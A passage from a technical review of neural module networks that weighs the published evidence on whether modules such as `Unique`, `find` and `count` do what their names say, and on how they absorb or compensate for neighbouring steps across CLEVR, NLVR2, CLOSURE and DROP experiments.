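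Finally, `Unique` may have selected the right object, and `Segment` may have drawn that selection incorrectly. In the templates that generate the expressions, only `Relate` or `Same` can follow `Unique`, so `Segment` never received output from `Unique` during training. A filter is often the last step before `Segment`, and the loss then compares its selection with the truth almost directly. Because the filter's weights are the same everywhere, it probably keeps a similar format in the middle of a program. The filters' outputs were legible partly because training had fitted them to `Segment`. `Unique` had no such pressure on it, and on unfamiliar feature maps `Segment` could draw almost anything, including something that often resembles a complement.

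The recovery after `Relate` makes it unlikely that `Unique` discarded the object. Modules of this type receive the picture only through the output of earlier modules, so `Relate` could hardly find what is to the left of a cube if its input didn't indicate which cube. But an IoU of 0.90 doesn't show that `Unique` always passed on the right object. If three things are to the left of the correct cube and two of them are also to the left of a wrong one, choosing the wrong cube still gives an IoU of about two thirds.

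A useful test would be to freeze the trained model and skip `Unique`, sending its input directly to `Relate` or `Same`. If these modules worked as well as before, they would not need whatever `Unique` changes, and the odd masks would come from `Segment` decoding the output of `Unique` incorrectly. If they failed, they would depend on the change. One could then train two small networks on the frozen feature maps, using the correct masks and object properties from the dataset. The first would predict the chosen object's mask from the output of `Unique`. The second would predict the object's size using only the cells just outside it, once before `Unique` and once after. If `Unique` only recodes its input, the first network should succeed and the second should do no better after `Unique` than before. If the second did improve, `Unique` would have spread information for the next step to use, as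 the preprocessing conjecture implies.

Adding training expressions that end in `Unique` would not settle the question. `Segment` would learn to read the module's output, but the loss would also start to correct the module, so the module being tested would no longer be the one that behaved strangely.

Until somebody runs such tests, the claim that `Unique` learned negation is too strong. The results show that its output lacks the form that `Segment` reads from the other modules but still carries enough information for the next step. The apparent complement is inconsistent, which is some evidence against a clean negation and fits the explanation that `Segment` can't reliably read the output, but it doesn't rule out preprocessing.

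### The claim that modules behave as intended

On their poster, Liu and colleagues call these results "the first direct and quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended". That description is reasonable for most of the filters and for `Intersect` and `Union`, although training had partly taught those modules to be readable. `Unique` is an exception in the same chart. Users of the model would not see this in the final masks, because the later modules compensate for it.

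Berlot-Attwell, reviewing module networks two years later, writes that fidelity was good but imperfect and that one module "ultimately functioned as a preprocessing step". The original researchers had offered the preprocessing explanation only as a conjecture, and Berlot-Attwell cites no new experiment that confirms it.

Liu and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for their main claim. They generated 10,000 expressions with a false premise, such as "the red sphere" for a scene without one. A model that follows the steps should end with an empty mask. IEP-Ref marked no pixels in more than a quarter of cases and at most 8 pixels in more than a third. This is impressive given that training included no such expressions, but in well over half of the cases the model still marked more than 8 pixels for an object that did not exist.

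The test is also weaker evidence about the modules than about the model, because the figures describe only the final mask. The two programs that Liu and colleagues show step by step don't contain `Unique`, so they provide no evidence about the exception.

If `Unique` and the modules that follow it have adapted to each other, this would matter most when someone rearranged the modules. A new program with a filter directly after `Unique` would give that filter feature maps in a form it had never received. Berlot-Attwell reports that the question-answering model from which IEP-Ref descends failed to generalise to CLOSURE, a test that puts familiar CLEVR steps into new combinations, even when it had the gold programs. This is some indirect evidence that modules adapt to their usual neighbours, but it doesn't identify `Unique` as the cause of the failure.

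### Clearer cases of learned negation

The best-measured case is the XOR task with handwritten digits. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) ran 20 training runs of the two-digit model from the previous section, with its shared classifier and fixed XOR. All 20 runs solved the task, but in 11 of them the classifier had learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

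This is close to what a coin toss would produce. On average, 99.8% of the labels were correct but only 45% of the digits were, with a standard deviation of 51 percentage points. The 45% average is misleading because no individual run needs to have been 45% accurate. Nine runs with nearly every digit right and eleven with nearly every digit wrong would produce these figures. The reversed classifiers were also highly confident, so the error could not be detected from their probabilities.

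In the same paper, changing the fixed rule from XOR to "not both digits are 1" removed the negation, and the same kind of classifier read 99.9% of the digits correctly. Under this rule, the label "false" occurs only with two 1s, so the classifier learns what a 1 looks like from those examples and then learns the 0 from the rest.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), the task was to compute the XOR of four digits, with a separate network for each position. Over five runs, a model with a fixed logical rule got 99% of the labels and 51% of the digits right, with a standard deviation of only 6 points. The paper interprets digit accuracy near 50% as a sign that training favors neither the correct reading nor the shortcut.

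The small spread suggests something more specific. For XOR to come out right, each network has to read its digit either correctly or in reverse, and an even number of them must be reversed. Eight combinations satisfy this, and in six of them exactly two networks are reversed, which gives a digit accuracy of 50%. If each run had reversed all four networks or none, its accuracy would have been near 0 or 100%, and the spread between runs would have been large. The typical run therefore probably had two honest readers and two that negated, under identical names. (The paper does not list the individual runs.)

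With three digits and one shared reader, the XOR rule does detect negation. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that two examples, one with three 0s and one with two 0s and a 1, are enough to exclude negation.

In the two XOR experiments that produced negation, a fixed rule followed the readers, so no later module could learn to undo the negation. *Composition and decomposition of GANs* (2019) describes one learned network undoing what another has done, as in the argument with T and T⁻¹. One network was meant to split a picture of a digit on a background into its two components, and another was meant to put them back together. When the researchers trained both jointly, the first network produced an inverted background and the second inverted it again, so the recombined picture came out right. Someone would notice that either network was wrong only by comparing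 the separated background with the original. The paper shows examples in a figure but doesn't report how often this happened.

The evidence for learned negation is limited to one inconsistent pattern in IEP-Ref, two sets of runs on toy tasks whose rules cannot detect the inversion, and some pictures from an image generator. The parts learned together in every case. None of these studies shows a module learning negation because the designers had removed a partner or trained the module alone. Subramanian and colleagues did remove modules, but they report that the remaining ones took on extra work, which is different from inverting a selection.

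## How a module takes over its neighbour's step

Some CLEVR questions ask about an object to the right of a given object. A module network can answer them by running `find` to locate the given object and then a different module to look to its right. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) reports that on one such question, `find` attended to the word "right" as well as to "metallic red thing", the object it was meant to locate. The paper suggests that `find` was using information about the next step. If a later module will look to the right of the red thing, the red thing is probably in the left half of the image, so `find` can concentrate its search there.

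This `find` module had everything it needed to do so. Its text input was a sum of the vectors of all the words in the question, with learned weights, so it could include any word. Its image input had two extra channels for the horizontal and vertical position of each location. The researchers also write of each module that "we do not restrict its behavior during training". But the evidence is a single example in a figure caption, and attending to "right" does not prove that the module used the word. One could test this by replacing "right" with "left" in the input to `find` alone and checking whether the search moves to the other half of the image.

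A module can generally take over its neighbour's step if it receives the information that the step requires and has enough capacity to use it. End-task training does not discourage this, because the answer is the same whichever module does the work. The later module also does not have to undo anything, as it would if the earlier module returned the complement of the correct set. If `find[car]` returns only the red cars, a correct `filter[red]` returns the same cars, since filtering for red twice gives the same result as filtering once. The change would therefore not show in the final answer even if the filter were hand-written.

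This kind of absorption can lead to a wrong answer if the program also uses the unfiltered set. In the program for "All the dogs are black", `find[dogs]` feeds one of the counts directly. If it returned only the black one of two dogs, both counts would be 1 and the model would wrongly answer "True". Yet Subramanian and colleagues show a network that correctly answers "False" even though its `find` misses one of the two dogs. They attribute the miss to `find` and `filter` having collapsed into one module. For the counts to differ, either a later module made up for the missing dog or the probabilities were far enough from 0 and 1 to give different totals.

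### Words that carry the rest of the sentence

Subramanian and colleagues built their module network for photographs on LXMERT, a Transformer that processes a sentence and the boxes in an image together. For the phrase "red car", the gold program is `filter[red](find[car])`, which specifies that `find` should use only the word "car". But LXMERT mixes information from the other words into the vector for "car" before `find` receives it, so the vector may also express "red". `find` can then learn to select only red cars, which leaves `filter[red]` with nothing to filter out.

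In Hu and colleagues' 2017 model, the extra word entered through the learned attention weights. Here the weights are fixed and correct, but the word's vector contains the extra information, so checking which words each module attended to would not reveal the problem.

In one of the paper's examples, the sentence is about llamas eating. When `find[llamas]` was given ordinary LXMERT vectors, it selected none of the llamas in the photograph. The researchers presume that it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating, and the photograph showed none. To remove the extra information, they blanked out every word that a module should not use and had LXMERT compute the module's input from the remaining words. With these decontextualised words, `find[llamas]` selected the right boxes.

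### Three designs for counting

A module can also take over steps that come before it. In the NLVR2 programs, a `count` module always comes near the end, so every correction to `find` and `filter` has to pass through it. If `count` can compute the number of black dogs directly from the image, the earlier modules receive little useful correction. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs that differ in what information `count` receives and how flexibly it can use it.

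Layer-count is the most flexible. It multiplies the vector vᵢ of each box by the probability pᵢ that the previous module assigned to that box, adds up the results and passes the sum through two small networks:

`count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σ pᵢvᵢ)))`

FF₁ and FF₂ are the small networks, and LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size. Because the box vectors come from LXMERT, they can contain information about the whole image and sentence. Going by the formula, the selection itself may also affect the count only weakly. Doubling all the probabilities doubles the sum, but LayerNorm removes most of that difference, so the last network probably has to rely more on the vectors' contents than on how many boxes the earlier modules selected. In one of the paper's examples, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, and `count` still returned the correct number, three.

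Sum-count is the simple version that adds up the probabilities, Σpᵢ. It has no weights and does not receive the image, so it can't do any of the earlier modules' work, and an error in the count directly corrects the probabilities. But it counts badly. If several boxes overlap on the same dog, it counts the dog several times, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to a count of one, even though there may be no object.

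Graph-count, which comes from earlier work on counting objects in photographs, is a compromise. It treats the boxes as nodes in a graph and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore those with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 weights and receives no image features, so it can correct for duplicates but cannot detect dogs itself.

### Scoring the modules on 536 examples

Measuring module-wise faithfulness requires knowing what each module should have selected. The researchers used crowd workers' step-by-step decompositions of the sentences in NLVR2 to generate gold programs for 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples. For 536 of the development examples, experts then drew the correct boxes for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` in the program. `with-relation` keeps the objects that stand in a given relation to others, and `relocate` moves from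 one object to a related one, for example from a dog to its tongue.

The drawn boxes rarely coincide exactly with those that the object detector proposes. The researchers therefore treated two boxes as aligned if their intersection over union was above 0.5, and counted a box as selected if the module gave it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that align with a drawn box. Recall is the share of drawn boxes that align with at least one selected box. The two combine into

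`F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)`

which is high only if both are high. Each example gets its own F1, and the final score is the average over examples. A perfect 1 is out of reach because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box, so the paper also gives the best score possible with the proposed boxes.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Overall F1 | F1 of `find` | F1 of `filter` |
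|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, pre-training | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
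| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Upper bound | – | 1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Pre-training here means first training `find` and `filter` on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, another dataset about photographs, with labels showing which boxes they should select. The main training on NLVR2 still used only the final answers.

Layer-count, the most accurate module network, had by far the least faithful modules. Its average precision and recall were both 0.39, but its average F1 was 0.11, so the two were seldom high on the same example. A module that selects nearly everything, for instance, has high recall and low precision. Removing `count`'s access to the image raised F1 to 0.28 and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Graph-count recovered 1.2 of those points with no loss of faithfulness. This is good evidence that the flexible `count` had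 been performing steps meant for the earlier modules.

The evidence that `find` absorbs the work of `filter` is less direct, but the scores are consistent with it. If `find` returns only red cars, it loses recall by omitting the others, but the `filter[red]` after it can still give the right output. Removing the context should therefore mainly help recall and `find`. With Graph-count alone, removing it raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51, and raised F1 by 0.07 for `find` but only 0.01 for `filter`. Precision fell, though, so some of the gain may come from modules selecting more boxes. That is a less natural explanation when the modules also had pre-training, because recall rose from 0.49 to 0.66 while precision hardly changed.

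A low F1 alone doesn't show that one module has taken over another's step, because ordinary mistakes lower it too. In the most faithful network, `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71, but scores were much lower for rarer objects, down to 0.05 for safety pins. `relocate` scored only 0.21, but the objects it had to find covered just 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`. Some of the gold programs also include unnecessary steps, which modules still have to learn from. For example, the program for "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended" uses `with-relation` where a simpler program would do.

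The size of the improvement depends on the averaging method. Pooling all the boxes before calculating F1 gives 0.11 for Layer-count and 0.38 for the best network. Averaging over individual uses of a module gives 0.39 and 0.55, which puts Layer-count only slightly behind plain Graph-count's 0.43. If selected boxes count against precision only when they overlap no drawn box, the figures are 0.25 and 0.62. The best network beat Layer-count on every version, and a permutation test gave p < 0.001 for each of the three averaging methods. That test shuffles scores between the two models example by example, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs. Even the best network achieved only about half of the possible 0.89.

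These results are from 2020, and later studies have tended to measure related things instead of repeating them. For example, *CodeV* (2025) examines agents that crop photographs to answer questions about them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judges whether each crop contains the object in question, and the score is the share of correct answers with at least one crop that does. This test is more lenient than F1 because one good crop is enough and bad ones don't lower the score. It would also miss the kind of absorption in the red car example, since a crop of a red car contains a car.

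### More faithful modules did not generalise better

Subramanian and colleagues used NLVR2 to test whether networks handle unfamiliar programs better when their modules perform the functions they are named for. They compared Layer-count, Sum-count and the most faithful Graph-count network in three tests. In the first, they trained on programs of at most seven modules and tested on longer ones. In the second, they trained on programs with at most one `filter` and tested on those with two or more. In the third, they trained on programs that never contained both `filter` and `with-relation`, then tested on programs that contained both.

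The more faithful networks did not generalise better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. The researchers give no scores for this, so it isn't clear how large the differences were. In their experiments on text, however, directly supervising the modules greatly improved generalisation.

Layer-count may depend less on the program than the other networks do. LXMERT reaches 71.7% without any program, so a network that gets most of the answer from LXMERT's vectors would lose little when the program is unfamiliar. Errors may also build up in the other networks. At an F1 of 0.47, modules still make many wrong selections, and each additional step that depends on those selections can make the answer worse. No experiment supports either explanation, but the result means good performance on new programs is not reliable evidence of faithful modules.

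In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, Rahman (2026) reports the opposite relationship for models that write out their reasoning. The steps there are statements in a reasoning trace, not the outputs of separately named modules, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

### Known modules in new combinations

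If a module has come to rely on its neighbours, it should work less well with new ones. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) gives modules new neighbours by recombining phrases from CLEVR questions. CLEVR identifies objects by their position ("left of the brown cube") or by a property they share with another object ("the same size as the brown cube"), but it uses the second kind of phrase in fewer types of question. CLOSURE uses that kind where CLEVR has only the first. One question, for example, is how many things are either cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object. CLOSURE has seven tests of 3,600 questions each, with images from CLEVR and programs made only of steps that occur in CLEVR.

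The researchers tested Johnson and colleagues' model under the name Tensor-NMN. They suspected that its interface, a block of 128 feature maps, let modules pass on too much, so they also designed Vector-NMN, whose modules pass on only a vector of 128 numbers. Each Vector-NMN module computes

`h₁ = R(U₁ * (γ₁ ⊙ x ⊕ β₁))`

`h₂ = R(U₂ * (γ₂ ⊙ h₁ ⊕ β₂) + x)`

`output = maxpool(h₂)`

where x stands for the image features, U₁ and U₂ are convolutions, and R sets negative values to zero. The scaling factors γ and shifts β, one per feature map, depend on the module's name and the vectors from earlier modules. Max-pooling keeps only the highest value in each feature map and discards its location. All modules share the same convolutions, so what distinguishes `same_size` from `union` is mainly a learned vector for its name.

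Both networks received the gold programs. For comparison, the researchers also tested each network on the most similar questions that CLEVR does allow. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five training runs for Tensor-NMN and ten for Vector-NMN:

| CLOSURE test | Tensor-NMN, familiar questions | Tensor-NMN, new combination | Vector-NMN, familiar questions | Vector-NMN, new combination |
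|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared property, with a position inside the phrase (`embed_spa_mat`) | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Position, with a shared property inside the phrase (`embed_mat_spa`) | 98.3 | 79.3 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Comparing two objects, one identified by a shared property (`compare_mat`) | 99.2 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| The same, with the other identified by position (`compare_mat_spa`) | 98.9 | 91.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
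| Position and shared property (`and_mat_spa`) | 99.0 | 64.9 | 98.1 | 86.3 |
| Simple description or shared property (`or_mat`) | 94.4 | 44.8 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Position or shared property (`or_mat_spa`) | 93.1 | 47.9 | 89.9 | 88.6 |

Tensor-NMN got worse on six of the seven tests. Its accuracy on the two "or" tests was especially poor considering that guessing would score 33%, since the answers are 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Vector-NMN stayed within 1.3 points of its familiar score on every test except the "and" one, where it lost almost 12 points.

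The researchers then fine-tuned Vector-NMN on 252 CLOSURE questions, 36 from each test, with their programs. After fine-tuning, it scored 87.8% on the "and" test. A model with the same type of parser but hand-written execution reached 100% after the same fine-tuning, so Vector-NMN's remaining errors probably came from its modules.

Gold programs make the test easier for the model. With a parser trained only on CLEVR, Vector-NMN scored 32.5% on the "and" test and 64.9% and 47.4% on the two "or" tests. From these scores alone, a user could not tell how much of the failure was due to the modules.

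### What a failure in a new combination implies

Tensor-NMN's failure suggests that its modules' roles depend on context. The programs were correct, the images were of a familiar kind, and the same network did well on closely matched questions. If `same_size` computed the set of other objects of the same size in a form that any later module could use, it shouldn't matter whether `union` came next. But in CLEVR, "and" and "or" never combine phrases about shared properties, so training could have divided the work between modules in a way that suits the usual programs and fails in others.

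But the accuracy scores do not prove this. `same_size` might select the right objects but encode them in a way that did not appear in `union`'s training. Each module would then do its own step on familiar inputs, and the failure would be the ordinary one of a network given unfamiliar data. Distinguishing the two cases would require comparing the modules' outputs with the correct sets in both familiar and new programs, which Bahdanau and colleagues did not do. That comparison could be difficult, because IEP-Ref uses the same kind of module and the outputs of its `Same` modules were already hard to interpret in ordinary programs.

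One of the seven tests has a flaw, but the flaw doesn't account for the result. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that `embed_mat_spa` questions are ambiguous. One asks about a sphere to the left of "the cyan object that is the same size as purple cube", and either the sphere or the cyan object could be the one that is the same size as the cube. A network with the gold program doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity, because the program specifies which reading to use.

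Modules of this design can also recombine well on simpler tasks. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, tested them on questions such as "Is D left of G?" about pairs of letters that the training questions never compared. Accuracy was 99.96% when training images contained five objects and 88.5% when they contained only the two in the question, so that the network saw each object with only one other. These results make an inherent defect in the modules less likely and suggest that the variety of combinations in training matters.

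High scores on CLOSURE do not prove that modules are faithful either. Two modules that had consistently exchanged part of their work could still succeed in every program that used both in the usual order. Berlot-Attwell calls CLOSURE a necessary but insufficient test, since its questions are never more complex than those in CLEVR. Vector-NMN is also harder to inspect than Tensor-NMN in one respect, because its modules pass on no locations and researchers cannot simply draw a mask of what each one selected.

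### Whether a smaller interface is the remedy

Vector-NMN has a smaller interface than Tensor-NMN, but its modules also receive the image and share their convolutions. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore tested two intermediate designs: Tensor-NMN with the image as an extra input to every module, and a version of Vector-NMN that passed on full feature maps instead of the pooled vector. Both did worse on CLOSURE than on familiar questions, so the researchers concluded that max-pooling was a key cause of Vector-NMN's improvement. The results show that image access and shared convolutions are not enough without pooling. The researchers did not add pooling to an otherwise unchanged Tensor-NMN, so they did not establish whether it would be enough on its own.

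Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, got good results with an even larger interface. They built each module from Transformer layers. Each module passes on 150 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 115,000 numbers, more than four times as many as in Tensor-NMN. As in Tensor-NMN, only the first module receives the original image features. With gold programs, the network averaged 95.4% on CLOSURE when its modules formed a tree and 90.9% when they formed a single chain, compared with 94.4% for Vector-NMN. A large interface therefore doesn't make modules fail in new combinations, though it may give them room to adapt to their neighbours.

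Yamada and colleagues also changed how the modules divided the work. The chain version normally has 26 modules, one for each operation. When they used 12 modules and assigned them by position in the program, regardless of the operation, accuracy fell to 92.2% on CLEVR and 68.4% on CLOSURE. Assigning each of the 12 modules a group of similar operations gave 93.7% on CLOSURE, and grouping the operations at random gave 93.0%, compared with 90.9% for one module per operation. It therefore helped to use the same module each time an operation occurred, but that module could also handle other operations. The researchers judged from attention maps that the modules "learn their functions properly", but did not score them against correct outputs.

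More separation can even make recombination worse. D'Amario and colleagues gave Vector-NMN a separate image encoder for each of eight groups of operations, such as those concerning colour or size. This raised accuracy on objects with unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour from 73.2% to 77.3%. But the modified network did worse than the original on all seven CLOSURE tests. On `or_mat`, for example, it scored 70.3% instead of 91.5%. The researchers suggest that having more modules makes the networks assembled in testing differ more from those assembled in training. They call this a pilot experiment and leave open how general the effect is.

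For these comparisons, D'Amario and colleagues, Yamada and colleagues, and Bogin and colleagues all reprint Vector-NMN's scores with gold programs from the original CLOSURE results instead of measuring them again.

Bogin and colleagues provided new evidence that letting each word's representation carry information from the whole sentence can hurt accuracy. Their model works out which objects each phrase refers to using only the words in that phrase, then combines short phrases into longer ones. It learns from final answers and needs no gold programs. When the researchers mixed information from the whole question into each word before this process, accuracy on CLEVR barely changed, from 99.1% to 98.9%, but accuracy on CLOSURE fell from 96.1% to 87.5%. The drop varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points.

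The researchers also scored the intermediate outputs of the main version. For phrases that the model had correctly treated as units, the selected objects had an average F1 of 0.959 on CLEVR and 0.947 on CLOSURE. These scores are far above the 0.47 on NLVR2, but CLEVR and CLOSURE use synthetic images, and the scores leave out the 17–18% of expected phrases that the model did not treat as units. Absorption was rare among the model's mistakes. In one of 25 CLOSURE errors the researchers examined, the general-purpose visual module handled both the intersection of two sets and the search for objects of the same shape in a single step, and selected the wrong objects.

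## What happens when a module is left out or trained alone

A flexible module can perform a neighbouring module's step even when that neighbouring module is present. If the neighbouring module is missing from the library, some other module has to perform its step for the model to answer questions that need it. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as compensation and illustrate it with a question about the longest touchdown in a football game.

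The full program for this question is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. Suppose the passage describes touchdowns of 3, 75 and 2 yards. `find` should give each of them a third of its probability, and `find-max-num` should then compare the lengths and return the 75-yard one. If the library has no `find-max-num`, the program is just `find[touchdown]`, and the output of `find` is the answer. Training then rewards `find` for putting all its probability on the 75-yard touchdown, even though its name and argument suggest that it should select all three.

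Other questions still need all three touchdowns. `count(find[touchdown])` gives the wrong number if `find` returns only the longest. `find` uses the same weights for both questions, so it can return different touchdowns for them only if its inputs differ. In this model they probably do, because the language model BERT encodes the question first and mixes information from the other words into the vector for "touchdown", much as LXMERT did for the sentences about photographs. `find` can therefore learn to return one touchdown if the question contains "longest" and all of them if it contains "how many", even though the program contains the same call in both cases.

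### An illustration with no NOT module

The same reasoning applies to negation. In an invented example, a picture shows five objects, two of them red, and the question is "How many things are not red?" The library has `find`, `filter` and `count`, but no module for NOT. The closest program is `count(filter[red](find[things]))`, which gives 2 if every module does what its name indicates, but the correct answer is 3.

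Which module compensates depends on where the word "not" enters the model. If it reaches `filter`, perhaps through the vector for "red", `filter` can learn to select the three other objects. If it reaches only `count`, `count can learn to subtract the number of selected objects from five, and `filter[red]` can still select red things. If it reaches neither module, the result depends on the training questions. When all of them are negated, `filter[red]` can learn to select everything that isn't red, and anyone reading the program would wrongly assume that it selects the red things. When some questions ask how many things *are* red, the model has the same program and inputs for two questions with different answers, so it must get one wrong.

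A library can support negation without a module called NOT. The library that Subramanian and colleagues used for photographs has a hand-written module, `discard`, which removes one selection from another by computing max(p₁ − p₂, 0) for each box. For example, `discard(find[things], filter[red](find[things]))` selects the things that are not red, so no learned module has to supply the negation. A learned module has to compensate for a missing operation only if no combination of the available modules can perform it, or if the parser never produces such a combination.

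### Measuring module outputs on DROP

To test the argument about missing modules, Subramanian and colleagues trained versions of a module network on DROP, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used the modules of Gupta and colleagues and added `addition`, `subtraction` and `extract-answer`. For 215 questions held out of training, they wrote gold programs, which they ran in this test, and marked the spans of text that each module should select.

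Most of these modules output a probability for each word of the passage, and the probabilities add up to 1. The score for one output is

`I = −Σᵢ log(Σⱼ pⱼ)`

where i runs over the correct spans, j runs over the words in span i, and pⱼ is the probability that the module gives to word j. This measure is akin to cross-entropy, and lower is better. In the touchdown example, a `find` that gives each of the three touchdowns a third of its probability scores 3 · log 3, or about 3.3 with natural logarithms. A `find` that has taken over the work of `find-max-num`, with 98% on the longest touchdown and 1% on each of the others, scores about 9.2. The measure therefore penalises this kind of compensation heavily.

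With N correct spans, the best (lowest) possible score is N · log N, because the module has to divide its probability among them. Only outputs with a single correct span can score 0, so `find`, which often has to select several spans, will tend to score worse than `relocate` even if both work equally well. Comparing the same module across different models is therefore safer than comparing different modules.

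In the results below, answer F1 measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, and higher is better. The other columns give the cross-entropy score. "Programs supplied" means that training included programs the researchers had generated with heuristics for 4,000 questions.

| Model | Answer F1 | Overall | `find` | `filter` | `relocate` | `find-min-num`, `find-max-num` | `find-num`, `find-date` |
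|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With `extract-answer`, no programs supplied | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| Without `extract-answer`, no programs supplied | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Programs supplied, module outputs not supervised | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Programs supplied, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 10.6 |
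| Programs supplied, module outputs supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.6 |

Supervising module outputs improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) without reducing answer F1. The supervision used heuristic targets and applied only to `find-num` and `find-date`, which link an event in the passage to its number or date. Yet `find` and `filter`, which had no targets, improved about as much, probably because a module with a fixed role gives its neighbours more useful corrections. If `find-num` has to return the length of the touchdown it receives, it can no longer compensate when `find` points to the wrong place.

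### What the score of 8.4 shows

The model without sorting and comparison modules, such as `find-max-num` and `num-compare`, was the direct test of whether other modules compensate for missing ones. Subramanian and colleagues write that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" and conclude that modules for such basic operations are crucial. But 8.4 is worse only than the 6.5 of the model with supervised outputs, and it is better than the 11.2 of the model without that supervision (lower scores are better).

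The right comparison depends on whether the 8.4 model also had supervised outputs, which the paper does not state. Its appendix on training describes only the model for photographs. *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language* (Gupta, 2021), a dissertation by one of the paper's lead authors, repeats the table and the word "deteriorates" but does not add this detail.

If the outputs were supervised, removing the modules worsened the overall score by 1.9. The score for `find` worsened by 2.0, as expected from the touchdown argument, and those for `find-num` and `find-date` worsened by 3.0, while those for `filter` and `relocate` hardly changed. If the outputs were not supervised, removing the modules improved the overall score by 2.8, which contradicts the argument the experiment was meant to support. The first reading is more likely, though not certain, because of the word "deteriorates"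 and because the `filter` score of 11.1 is much closer to the supervised model's 10.7 than to the unsupervised model's 16.9.

The table also gives the 8.4 model a score of 1.3 for `find-min-num` and `find-max-num`, which is odd because these are sorting modules and the researchers name `find-max-num` among those they removed. Presumably they put the modules back to run the gold programs, in which case `find` was tested next to a module that had been absent from its training.

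The paper also shows one example of this model's output, in which `find[touchdown run]` misses a 2-yard run by Clinton Portis in a passage that also mentions a 3-yard run by him. This error would be expected if `find` had learned to look for the longest run. But a single example could easily be an ordinary mistake, and the passage also words the two runs differently, calling one a "TD run" and the other a "rushing TD".

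There is therefore a good argument that modules compensate for a missing one, but the direct evidence is weak. A clearer experiment would train models with and without `find-max-num`, each with and without supervised outputs, and score `find` separately on questions that ask for a longest or shortest item. If `find` compensates for a missing `find-max-num`, it should do worse on those questions in particular.

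### Adding a module that can do everything

Subramanian and colleagues added `extract-answer` to the library because some DROP questions need reasoning that none of the other modules can express. It predicts the answer from BERT's representation of the passage without any intermediate steps. For those questions, `extract-answer` can be the whole program.

Without supplied programs, the model had an answer F1 of 63.5 and an overall cross-entropy of 9.5 with `extract-answer`, compared with 60.8 and 6.9 without it. Including the module therefore raised answer F1 by 2.7 points but made the other modules less faithful, especially `find`, whose cross-entropy rose from 8.1 to 13.3.

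The researchers give two reasons. First, whenever the parser chooses `extract-answer`, the other modules don't take part in answering, so they learn nothing from the question. Second, training adapts BERT, which all the modules share, to do the reasoning internally. Layer-count, the flexible counting module in the NLVR2 experiments, had a similar effect because it too could bypass the steps before it. In the DROP model, however, `find` may score poorly just because it has had less training, rather than because it has learned another module's function.

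Comparing these two models with the three that had supplied programs is risky, because the paper does not specify whether the two groups also differed in other ways, such as access to `extract-answer` or supervision of outputs. The model without `extract-answer` scored 6.9, far better than the 11.2 of a model that had 4,000 programs to learn from, but supplying programs may not be the reason the second model's modules were less faithful.

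### From maximum to minimum

Another DROP experiment tested whether modules that had learned their roles could work in programs they had not been trained on. Subramanian and colleagues took the questions with gold programs and split them by operation. Training included questions that required a maximum or a "greater than" comparison, while the test questions required a minimum or "less than". The model received the gold programs in both training and testing. Answer F1 on the test questions was 78.3 with supervision of module outputs and 32.3 without it.

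Gupta concludes that modules generalise better to new programs when they have learned their intended operations. The touchdown example suggests how this could happen. If every training question about length is about the longest touchdown, `find` can return only that touchdown without causing an error, because `find-max-num` would choose it anyway. When `find-min-num` replaces `find-max-num`, it needs the shortest touchdown, which `find` has left out. Supervising `find-num` discourages some of these arrangements, because the links between events and numbers then have to be correct even when the final answer doesn't depend on them.

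The researchers did not score the modules on this split, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Supervision could also have helped by teaching the model to read numbers and dates better, which all of these questions require. Still, the 46-point gain is large, and it contrasts with the NLVR2 experiments, in which more faithful modules did not handle new programs better. One difference is that supervision on DROP directly taught the skill the new operations depend on.

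### One module for many operations

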